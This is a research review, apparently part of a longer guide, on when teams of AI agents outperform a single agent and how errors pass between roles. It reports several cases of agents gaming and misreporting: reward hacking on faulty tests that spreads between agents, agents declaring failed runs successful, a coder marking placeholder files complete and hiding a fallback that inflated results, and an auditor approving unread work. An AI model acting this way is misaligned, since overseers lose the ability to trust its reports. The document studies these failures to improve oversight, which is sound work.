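#### The 45 percent threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 260 results and derived a rule of thumb from it. Adding more agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead.

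They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The p-value they cite, 0.004 after a correction for having only six sets of tasks, is for a different term in the model, which measures whether designs score higher on tasks that a single agent finds easier, as one would expect. The term that produces the threshold has a p-value of 0.105 under the same correction, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The office tasks are also an exception, since the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9 percent. However, the rule fitted 94 percent of the 16 combinations of model and software benchmark.

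The statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing. For three newer language models on web search, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best, but a different design was best each time. The best team still beat the single agent in all three cases, by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with each of two Gemini 3.0 models.

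### Two meanings of error amplification

People often quote two other findings from the study, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that the independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

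Kim, Gu and colleagues use two measures with similar names. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On SWE-bench Verified, the independent team failed on 55.6 percent of tasks and the single agent on 47.8 percent, a ratio of 1.16. They put the usual range at about 1.1 to 1.3, but the ratio was 0.57 for the centralised team on financial analysis, which failed little more than half as often as the single agent.

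The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures. A single agent has a value of 1.0 by definition. The value is 5.1 for the hybrid design and 7.8 for the decentralised design.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Each design has a single value for all six sets of tasks, so the figures can't show anything specific to software, let alone research. The highest value also belongs to the independent agents, which never communicate, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures for that design when they sorted errors by type. The trace-level measure also did not independently predict success once they controlled for the other factors (p = 0.658).

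There is stronger evidence for the broader idea that checking helps. On average, the three designs in which agents or an orchestrator compared results made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while the independent team made 4.6 percent more. Neither 17.2 nor 4.4 should serve as a multiplier for how errors pass from one role to the next, which is a separate matter.

### What the experiment leaves open

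Each of the two software benchmarks used a sample of only 20 tasks, so the score for any one model and design is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty, but the hybrid team's deficit on SWE-bench Verified is only about two runs in 160, which could easily be due to chance. The independent team's deficit is about 12 runs.

The experiment also varied which agents communicate with each other, but mostly didn't test specialisation. None of the designs gives a planner requirements that the executor can't read, or has a reviewer start afresh and run the tests. The results are therefore better evidence about coordination overhead than about the value of a planner, an executor or a reviewer.

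The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the 45 percent rule is roughly right, better models should make teams less useful on these tasks and move the benefit to harder ones. Training could also change when teams help. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will move from building teams with prompts to training models to cooperate.

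### Cost and accuracy in software engineering

A fair test for software would give a role-divided team and one strong agent the same budget. The scaling experiment comes closest, but it has the problems just described. Most of the other evidence compares teams with other teams or lacks a single-agent baseline.

Jiang and colleagues compared mixed teams with single-model teams, and their cost figures suggest one financial reason to divide the work. The executor typically cost six times as much per task as the planner because it read all the output from its tools. A team could therefore save money by using an expensive model to plan and a cheap one to execute. Across the five sets of tasks, mixed teams matched the best single-model team at between 1.4 and 12 times lower cost. The largest savings came from executors that ran on rented hardware. One agent doing the whole job might have been cheaper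 still, but the comparison did not include this.

A reviewer can also be cheap to run if it has its own specialized model. Cognition and Applied Compute trained SWE-check, a small model that only detects bugs. On Cognition's internal tests, it matches Claude Opus 4.6 and runs about ten times as fast.

In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents shared one codebase and wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The project cost $20,000 over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the finished compiler of 100,000 lines could build the Linux operating system. This is impressive evidence that agents can write software in parallel, which Yan had advised against, but we can't tell from it what one agent could have built with the same $20,000.

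### A team against a single research agent

Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison on research tasks. They tested AutoScientists, the system without a central planner, against Autoresearch, a single agent, on improving the training of a small language model. Both aimed to lower the model's error in predicting unseen text, and AutoScientists reached the target 1.9 times as fast. In another test, both started from a training method that was already good. The team of agents found seven further improvements, while the single agent found none.

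On BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical machine learning tasks, AutoScientists reached the 74th percentile of human leaderboards on average, about 8 points above the best earlier AI agent.

Gao and colleagues matched the budget for experiments, which is sensible if running experiments is the main expense. But the systems may not have spent the same on language-model tokens, since the debates on AutoScientists' forum use tokens too. The comparison shows that a team can get more out of a fixed number of experiments, but it is weaker evidence that a team gets more out of a fixed amount of money.

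This task also suited a team because the agents could try many changes separately, they all saw which ones had failed, and they could tell from a single score whether a change was an improvement.

### Which stages of research suit a team

The best predictor of whether several agents will do better than one is whether each can do its part without knowing the choices made in the others. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also treats independent subtasks as a sign that delegation is worthwhile. It helps if the material is too much for one agent's context, and if there is a reliable way to check or compare the agents' results. The single agent's performance must also leave room for improvement, and the result must be valuable enough to justify the extra tokens.

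Literature search has most of these features. Agents can read different papers at the same time, and the papers soon exceed what one context can hold. The gains may still be modest, as they were for web search in the scaling experiment, where agents had to communicate to gain anything. In Ana's case, a searcher that returned only the name of a popular baseline would have left out the most important fact about it, which was how weak it was.

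Running many similar experiments also suits several agents. If Ana wanted to compare 40 filters, several executors could test a few each. They would have to use the same training messages, test messages and scoring rule, so someone should specify these in writing before they start. Agents can likewise propose ideas in parallel, at least where a quick experiment can show which ideas are good.

Designing a study, writing the code for one experiment and interpreting the results are much harder to separate. The choice of baseline affects the code, and both affect what the result means. These stages resemble the Minecraft tasks, where dividing a short chain of steps only added work, and they are the kind of task Yan had in mind. Writing the paper is probably similar, because the claims in the abstract have to match the methods and figures. The evidence for these stages is indirect, though, since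 none of the six sets of tasks involves designing a study or writing a paper.

Although review depends on all the earlier work, a reviewer may do better without the author's reasoning in its context. A reviewer also reads the work without changing it, so adding one fits the narrower class of teams that Cognition now accepts.

For Ana's two filters, I expect one agent to be enough for the planning, experiment and summary, with a second to check the work.

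## How an error passes from role to role

A second agent that checks Ana's work may correct a mistake, overlook it, or change something that was right. The check makes her final paragraph more reliable only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which depends partly on how good the work was before the check.

### Propagation, accumulation and shared mistakes

*Error propagation* means that an error in one role carries over into the work of later roles. If Ana's planner picks a weak baseline, the executor and the reporter can both do their jobs properly and still produce a wrong recommendation.

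Errors can also accumulate without passing from one role to another. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 5 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, whether one agent or ten do the work.

Several agents may also make the same mistake independently. Suppose the planner and the reviewer both wrongly treat a filter from a well-known paper as a strong baseline, because their models learned this from the same old articles. The reviewer would have chosen that baseline without seeing the plan, so its approval doesn't show that the error passed to it from the planner.

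Correcting the plan and rerunning the later roles can show where an error came from. If the summary is then correct, the error had propagated from the plan. Any errors that remain come from the later roles. Asking the reviewer to choose a baseline without seeing the plan can show whether it merely followed the planner or would have made the same mistake independently. Without such tests, a chain of errors in a log may be a mixture of propagated errors, new errors by later roles, and the same mistake made independently by several roles.

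### What one handoff does to the error rate

Let *e* be the share of inputs that are wrong when they reach a role. The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of these wrong inputs that the role turns into right outputs. The *harm rate*, *h*, is the share of right inputs that it turns into wrong outputs. After the role has acted, the wrong outputs consist of the wrong inputs it failed to repair, e(1 − r), and the right inputs it spoiled, (1 − e)h. The new share of errors is therefore

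e′ = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h.

If a reviewer with a repair rate of 0.3 and a harm rate of 0.05 checks 1,000 pieces of work, and the author got 400 of them wrong, the reviewer repairs 120 and leaves 280. It also spoils 30 of the 600 that were right, so 310 end up wrong and the error rate falls from 40 to 31 percent. If a better author got only 100 wrong, the same reviewer repairs 30 and leaves 70, but it spoils 45 of the 900 that were right, so the error rate rises from 10 to 11.5 percent.

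The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better author leaves it fewer errors to repair and more good work to spoil. The reviewer helps only if it repairs more than it spoils, so er must be greater than (1 − e)h, which means that e must be above h/(r + h). For this reviewer, the break-even value of e is about 14.3 percent.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this. Successive reviews lower the weaker author's error rate from 40 percent to 31, 25.2 and 21.3 percent, approaching 14.3 percent. The better author's rate rises towards the same number. After enough reviews, the quality of the result depends on the reviewers and no longer on the author.

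The rule treats each piece of work as either right or wrong, which suits an exam question better than a paper. It also takes r and h as fixed, but r may well fall as e falls, because a good author's remaining errors are probably the hard ones. The harm rate is easier to control. A reviewer that can only comment does less damage than one that rewrites the text, provided the author is free to ignore a bad objection. With either kind of reviewer, someone has to measure both rates.

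### Repair and harm in a three-role pipeline

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured both rates in a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, which Barrak calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the methods and Claude Sonnet 4 in the results. Barrak tested eight of the 27 ways to assign the three models to the three roles. The tasks were multiple-choice questions: 263 from the exam collection AGIEval, 283 logic problems from LogiQA and 127 programming questions from PythonIO.

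In Barrak's study, the planner reads the question and picks an answer rather than writing a plan. The executor sees that answer and picks again, and the critic sees both and gives the final answer. A "planner error" is therefore a wrong first answer. Barrak concludes that the planner's quality dominates the outcome, but the study doesn't measure how much damage a bad research plan does.

The published repair rates also look strangely low because Barrak divided the repairs by all the questions, including those that were already right. The highest rate is 10.01 percent, for Claude as executor. Claude was the executor in three of the configurations, so it handled 3 × 263 = 789 AGIEval questions, and 79 repairs out of 789 is 10.01 percent. Every other rate in the table fits the same pattern. The table also covers only AGIEval, although its caption describes the rates as aggregated.

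A true repair rate is the number of repairs divided by the number of wrong inputs only. If each planner's errors were spread evenly across its configurations, Claude received about 161 wrong answers as executor and repaired 79, or roughly half. Gemini repaired 10 of about 74, and GPT-4o 12 of about 142. Even these figures don't show that Gemini is a "weak corrector", as Barrak calls it, because a repair rate also depends on whose errors the model receives. About two thirds of the wrong answers Claude received came from GPT-4o, the weakest model on this set. As executor, Gemini received only Claude's errors and its own, which were probably on harder questions.

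Converting Barrak's percentages back into question counts gives a direct test of the rule. The table shows how many answers were wrong after the first role and after the last, for each model that answered first.

| First model | AGIEval | LogiQA | PythonIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 213 → 84 of 526 | 162 → 136 of 566 | 28 → 15 of 254 |
| Claude | 106 → 87 of 789 | 187 → 162 of 849 | 15 → 9 of 381 |
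| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 → 57 of 789 | 129 → 129 of 849 | 3 → 4 of 381 |

When GPT-4o answered first, the later roles removed three fifths of its errors on AGIEval. When Gemini answered first, the total across the three sets was 190 errors both before and after the later roles acted. The rule predicts this result for a strong author, but the comparison is imperfect because the models in the later roles also differed.

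The best pipelines therefore did little better than the best single model. Gemini alone got 243 of the AGIEval questions right, and the best pipeline got 246. The best pipeline also led by three questions on LogiQA but had no lead on PythonIO. Barrak recommends using Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That pipeline scored the same as Gemini alone on AGIEval and PythonIO, and slightly lower on LogiQA (83.75 against 84.45 percent). According to Barrak, the accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

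The study's best-known result is that an "accountable" pipeline, with structured handoffs, beats a simple one by up to 36 points. The largest gain came on PythonIO with Claude in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61.42 to 97.64 percent. But the methods section describes the accountable version as the same pipeline with logging added, and logging alone can't improve the answers. The results section describes a protocol that also validates each output and passes it on in a consistent format.

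Even that can't explain most of the gain. Claude answered 54 percent of the PythonIO questions correctly alone and 96 percent as the planner in the accountable pipeline, although the planner answers before any handoff. Something else must have changed, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the way the program read the answers. Three GPT-4o roles in a simple pipeline also beat a single GPT-4o on all three sets, which contradicts Barrak's suggestion that simple pipelines generally did worse than single agents.

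The paper also gives two different LogiQA scores for the pipeline with Gemini in the first two roles and GPT-4o as critic, 82.28 percent in a table and 85.51 percent in the text. The counts above use 85.51 percent because only that score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 283.

Barrak's useful contribution is the method of saving the answer after every role and comparing each one with the correct answer. The published rates should not go into the formula.

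### What goes wrong in failed runs

Multiple-choice questions make errors easy to count, but they leave out most of what agents say to one another. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at the agents' complete traces. They closely analyzed 150 traces to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

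MAST groups the 14 kinds into three categories:

- *System design issues* account for about 44 percent of the labels. Examples are disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* accounts for about 32 percent. For instance, an agent ignores what another has told it, or fails to ask for clarification.
- *Task verification* accounts for about 24 percent, and includes checks that are missing or wrong.

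These percentages are shares of all the labels, and one run can have several labels, so they don't mean that poor design caused 44 percent of the failed runs. Runs that succeeded had flaws too, so a label doesn't prove that the flaw caused a failure. The models are also old now.

MAST classifies flaws by kind, and an error can pass from one role to the next through any of these kinds. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from the verification category. In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the final estimate was confident but poorly supported.

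The categories may also fit some research pipelines better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own context instead, some of the failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise, while others, such as failing to ask for clarification, get worse.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates to study how agents respond to one another's answers. Typically, three, five or seven agents first answered a question alone, then revised their answers after reading everyone else's, for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. The researchers sorted the failures in these 3,211 debates into six categories: reasoning,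 communication, consensus, recovery, coordination and the use of tools or evidence.

Failures of recovery, where the group had a chance to correct itself and didn't, appeared in 94.9 percent of the failed debates, and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4 percent. Unlike the MAST figures, these are shares of failed debates, and they overlap because one debate can have both kinds of failure.

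Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2 percent still contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were as common in them as in the failed debates (35 percent in both). But the group held on to a wrong reading of the question in 60 percent of the failed debates, compared with 8 percent of the successful ones. Some of that difference comes from how the debates were labelled. A language model labelled the successful debates without knowing how they ended, while the prompt for the failed ones was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues therefore rely only on the large differences.

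They also counted how often the majority was right at the start and at the end. Those counts are enough to calculate repair and harm rates with the correct denominators, with the first majority as the input and the final answer as the output.

| Questions | Wrong at first | Repair rate | Harm rate | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 61% | 34% | 9% | 44% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 93% | 61% | 5% | 37% |
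| Ethics | 30% | 11% | 17% | 39% |

Debate reduced errors overall but increased them on the ethics questions. On those questions, the groups began with the fewest errors and were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. At those rates, debate would reduce errors only if more than 61 percent of the first answers were wrong.

The medical agents could look things up in textbooks, while the ethics agents had only each other's opinions. A direct comparison also suggests that evidence matters. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving the agents retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent, while giving them explicit roles had no detectable effect. These were debates about short questions, and Pitre and colleagues note that their data don't cover long projects where agents work mainly through files. Still, an agent in a later role in a research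 pipeline is in a similar position, and it has a much better chance of repairing an error if it can consult something other than the earlier agent's conclusion.

### Four research projects

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) followed errors through whole research projects. They built a pipeline of six agents, running mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents generated an idea, turned it into hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the output, revised the project if necessary and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. All the agents worked in a shared folder. Four ideas got as far as experiments, and one became a published paper.

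The clearest chain of errors occurred in a project on world models, neural networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. These models usually learn by reconstructing images of the environment pixel by pixel. The project instead proposed comparing images through a vision-language model's representations of them, so that training would emphasize what matters in the images. Its baseline was Dreamer, an established method.

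1. The plan assumed that training would use a fixed set of recorded images. Dreamer has to collect new experience as it learns, so the plan had already undermined the baseline.
2. The instructions mentioned modern machine learning practices. The coding agent took this as a reason to rewrite Dreamer in a different programming framework, and the new version didn't work on the kind of control task that the project used.
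3. The rewritten code passed zeros to the program in place of the real rewards. The part of Dreamer that learns to predict rewards therefore had nothing to learn from.
4. The training became unstable, the plots showed zeros and the evaluation scores lost their meaning.
5. The agent also added a command that stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the network it was supposed to train, so the run could not have tested the idea anyway.
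6. The evaluation agent found that the baseline performed 95 percent below published results, and concluded that the experiment had not been a valid test.

This sequence contains several kinds of error, although Trehan and Chopra present it as one cascade. The missing rewards led directly to the zeros in the plots, so this error did propagate. The command in step 5 looks like a separate mistake, since missing rewards are no reason to cut off the training signal. Correcting the rewards would not have fixed that command or the unsuitable data from step 1.

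In a project on teams of game-playing agents, the coding agent was told to use a different software library in place of an outdated one, but whenever something else failed, it blamed the new library and put the old one back. No earlier role had passed on this mistake. Trehan and Chopra attribute it to the model's training data. If they are right, any agent running on the same model might repeat it.

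The evaluation agent also caught a serious error in another project, which was supposed to combine a world model with a method for searching possible plans. The code was so slow that it finished less than 1 percent of the training steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the search with a simpler, standard method. The evaluation agent reported that the method's name no longer matched what the code did. It also noticed that the new method and the baseline both had nearly perfect scores because the test environment was too easy. That problem started with the hypothesis, and no role had caught it before the experiment ran.

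In both world-model projects, the pipeline detected the errors but did not repair them. The evaluation kept a false result out of a paper, but it came too late to save the experiment. Raising the same objection to the plan before coding began would have taken almost no effort.

The successful project tested whether unusually varied answers from a language model reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. When they didn't, the revision agent rescued the project by changing the question to why the method fails. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

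But that project also produced degenerate output that no agent flagged until a person stepped in, and the first drafts played up the positive results. Trehan and Chopra attribute this habit of declaring success to the evaluating agents' reliance on the coding agent's reports about its own work instead of the raw logs. If the coding agent reports a failed run as a success, every agent that reads only the report will start from the same false statement.

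Four projects are too few to estimate a repair or harm rate, and Trehan and Chopra identified the failures by observation, without controlled reruns. Their cases do show that the same evaluation agent can catch one error and miss another, which would not be visible in a single repair rate.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A later role can inherit a way of working as well as a wrong result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct program failed because its expected answer was wrong. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.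 An agent cheated if, for example, its program recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

Vaid placed some of the agents in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

In the first round, 33 percent of the team agents cheated, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone. The team agents had nothing to copy, because the record was still empty. Another experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. The team agents that cheated in the first round had each done so separately, in response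 to the same instruction.

A teammate's example had a further effect. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Because only the record changed, this is much stronger evidence of transmission than a chain of errors in a log.

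Cheating can spread from agent to agent even when a reviewer doesn't approve it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read and label each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, or 34 percent, cheated as well.

Vaid offers two explanations for how cheating spreads. One is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The other is that the record shows them code that passed the tests when every honest program had failed. If that code is labelled "rejected", agents no longer have permission but can still see the method. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

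The 34 percent figure needs careful interpretation because that experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. In the other experiments, 6 or 44 percent of agents with an empty record cheated, depending on whether the instructions included the sentence about acceptance. The audit experiment compared different labels on the same cheat, so it is better evidence that a rejection gives only partial protection.

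The one-stage rule misses this because its formula assumes that a role affects later work only through the output it passes on. Vaid's reviewer blocked nearly every bad output, but the rejected code stayed in the context of the agents that worked next. A pipeline that keeps failed attempts in a shared folder has the same weakness. Keeping them is also useful, since the agents in AutoScientists needed fewer experiments when they could see which ones had already failed. Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

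Two other measures worked better. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat before the system had accepted the cheat, the number of agents who cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent cheated. Passing on less context also helped. Agents who continued in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70 percent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, and 32 percent if the first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent after an accepted cheat and 32 percent after an empty record.

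Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds after Vaid planted a single cheater. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

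Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether one agent passed an error to another or both were already prone to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it.

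## Checks that no role carries out

An error can also survive because no agent looks for it. A *gap between roles* is a necessary check that no role carries out, often because each agent leaves it to another.

Ana's weak baseline survived this way. The planner chose it, the executor ran it, and the reviewer checked whether the draft was clear. Nobody had the job of finding out whether a stronger baseline existed. If Ana had told the reviewer to search for stronger baselines and it had stopped after two papers, the check would have been assigned but done badly.

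These two problems need different remedies. A better model or clearer wording may help a reviewer that searches carelessly, but neither adds a check that no role was asked to do. To tell the problems apart, one can read each role's instructions and see which files it could open. If a role had the task and could open the necessary files, the role failed. If no role had the task, or the only role that had it could not open those files, there was a gap. One error can involve both problems, as when the planner made a bad choice and a gap let it through.

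### Thirty empty files

The most detailed case comes from Agon, the research system with 18 roles. In May and June 2026, Sun and colleagues used it to develop a router, a program that decides which of several existing robot models should handle a task. They required six key metrics to pass a threshold for statistical significance before the project could move from experiments to writing. On 2 June it moved on anyway:

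1. The coder agent produced more than thirty metrics files for the supposedly winning design. They held placeholder values instead of results, but the coder marked them as complete.
2. The auditor agent confirmed that the folders existed and that the number of files was right. It did not open a single metrics file.
3. The auditor reported that the data had passed every integrity check and that the project needed no more experiments. Of the project's 105 audit verdicts, this was the mildest.
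4. The scientist agent accepted the audit, and the paper stage began.
5. The system drafted a manuscript around results that did not exist.

The next morning, people found that the project had met none of the six thresholds and that the tables of results were full of question marks. The agents had also ignored four research directions that people had written into an earlier version of the project's state file.

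The post-mortem names five weaknesses:

- The audit verdict worked as an approval, an authority it should not have had.
- An update to the state file could overwrite people's instructions without leaving any record of the change.
- The scientist stopped because the audit called the work done, so neither of them checked whether it was.
- The coder could mark empty output as complete without validating it.
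- No role had to check whether the agents had carried out people's instructions.

Only the last of these is plainly a gap. Agon's auditor is supposed to check whether reported results are real, so it did its job badly when it left the files unopened. Its audit resembles what *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) calls "ritual review", where formal approval continues but is based on proxy signals instead of understanding. In Agon's case, the proxy signal was a file count.

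The comparison of the metrics with the six thresholds is harder to classify. According to the post-mortem, the auditor left this check to the reviewer. Agon's outside reviewer is supposed to approve the experiments before the stage ends, but the post-mortem does not record whether the reviewer ran or what it decided. If the reviewer did not run, the orchestration was at fault. If it ran and approved the experiments, it missed the empty files too.

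This is a single case, and according to a note above the case-study appendix, Agon generated the text to showcase its own capabilities. The main paper confirms only parts of the story, such as a draft built on invalid metrics files. The appendix is also inconsistent, because it reports that all 105 audits found problems that needed a response before work could continue, yet this audit sent the project on to the writing stage.

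### A fresh look at the same files

Sun and colleagues gave one language model, about as capable as any single agent in Agon, a copy of the project as it stood at the moment of failure. They told the model only that it was taking over the project and should decide the next step. It read the audit report, opened the metrics files and immediately found that the project had not met the thresholds.

This retest changed several things at once. One model replaced four agents, and it had not produced the files it was given. It also had an open instruction that invited it to review the work, while the auditor had a fixed job. Agon's critics are also supposed to start afresh, so the instruction may have mattered more than the fresh view. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run three tests several times each: give the same files to a fresh auditor with the original instructions, give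 them to a fresh team of four, and have one agent run the whole project from the start. The retest shows that a model could find the fault, but it is much weaker evidence that a single agent would have avoided it.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence against the appendix's argument that a single agent would have made the check because it is responsible for the entire chain. It gave single agents the code from published research and a nearly bare computer, and asked them to get the code working so that an experiment from the paper would run. Five models made 255 attempts at 51 tasks, and 181 attempts failed. In 102 of the failures, the agent chose to stop instead of running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it reported success.

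In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent ran a meaningful test of the software, but the test had the wrong target, was too easy or missed a requirement. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training a small number of parameters. It tested the method's own code on a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. The paper's experiment then crashed because it needed a library that the agent had never installed. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift". The agents' instructions asked for "a simple test", and the agents could not see the final test, which may explain some of the weak checks. Even so, an agent in charge of the whole job can declare it finished after checking the wrong thing.

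Agon made similar premature declarations, though no handoff could have caused them. It treated a five-episode trial as a finished result, and it reported that training had worked because the error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the robot still never completed the task.

### The missing baseline and the hidden fallback

Two other failures in the router project test the definition. The results meant little without the score of the best single robot model, measured under the same conditions. Agon evaluated some models on some tasks, with different settings, and never finished measuring the best model. It still wrote a full draft. By the time people compared the claims with the completed runs, the draft had reached version 14 and a review score of 4.8 out of 10.

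The scientist plans the runs, and the outside reviewer is supposed to check whether the experiments are complete, so two roles had this task and failed at it. After the system had nominally finished the runs, the baseline data still came from different conditions than the rest. No role had kept an index of which conditions produced which file, so people had to trace the files by hand.

The second failure began with a hidden fallback in the coder's program, which switched to the best single model whenever the router was unsure. The project was meant to test whether a router choosing among weaker models could beat that model, so it had to stay out of the pool. The scientist reported the inflated success rates as progress until people found them implausibly high and traced them to the code. About ten iterations of work had to be discarded.

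Here the coder departed from the plan, and the auditor, whose job covers both the plan and the code, did not notice. Both were failures to carry out an assigned role, but the next problem was closer to a missing check. People banned the fallback, and the coder removed one route to it but left another. No role was responsible for confirming that the agents had obeyed the ban, so people read the code themselves and removed the rest.

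The clearest example of a missing check comes from another Agon project, which ranked 22 models for analysing single-cell data. Two of them gave identical output because they were the same model downloaded from different sources. Each file was valid, and no role had the job of comparing one model's output with another's. People found the duplicate by writing a script that compared every pair.

### Does dividing the work always leave gaps?

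Sun and colleagues call the responsibility gap "an inherent property of role decomposition". They argue that each role covers only part of the project, nobody can assign every necessary check in advance, and no agent sees across all the roles. They conclude that only a human scientist can close the gap, because only the scientist spans every boundary between roles.

The first premise is true of most designs. The second is plausible, but it also applies to undivided work, since one agent or person can fail to think of a check. The third conflicts with the retest, where a model with access to the whole project found the fault. People's ability to see across roles also helps only when they look. In the router project, they looked the next morning in one case, but only after weeks of misleading results in another.

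Agon's failure taxonomy also conflicts with the conclusion. It lists 22 kinds of failure and sorts them by severity, by how to fix them, by whether the system can notice them, and by which model ability fails first. Ten are "invisible", meaning that only a human scientist with enough knowledge of the field could find them. But the taxonomy classes moving to the writing stage too early as visible, and fixable by a loop between a producer and a critic. It gives no frequencies, and its two main tables classify some entries differently. For example, giving up after one negative result is visible and fixable in one table, but invisible and not yet fixable in the other. Sorting by model ability also traces every failure to some ability of a model, so the taxonomy has no category there for a check that nobody assigned.

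Some of the invisible failures may need a person to notice them. In one experiment, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 episodes, and the system reported every episode as normal. A script could count contacts, but someone has to realise that they should be counted. *NeuriCo*, a report on 180 agent runs over 20 weeks, likewise concludes that agents execute research well but cannot judge its quality. This is a reason to keep a scientist involved, however many agents share the work.

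The appendix claims less than the main paper. It accepts that a person would not be strictly necessary if more agents, better prompts or procedural checks could eliminate these failures, but says none of these was in place at the time. It invites others to test these remedies.

### Teams that skip the test of the whole

A controlled experiment supports half of the claim. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

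With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. Teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely to test the assembled program on real data, notice the harm, or try to fix it once they noticed.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after adjustment for the choice of model. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers also controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, seen the harm and attempted a fix, so these three behaviours account for most of it.

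Dividing the work created a safety gap that an agent with a clear assignment could largely close, but most of the remedies failed. Having reviewers check each module did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better, though unevenly across models. The reliable remedy was to combine the lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

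The evidence is limited because all the agents were Claude models and an AI annotator labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome. A lower score also partly reflects a different choice between safety and cost, since the two goals conflict. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

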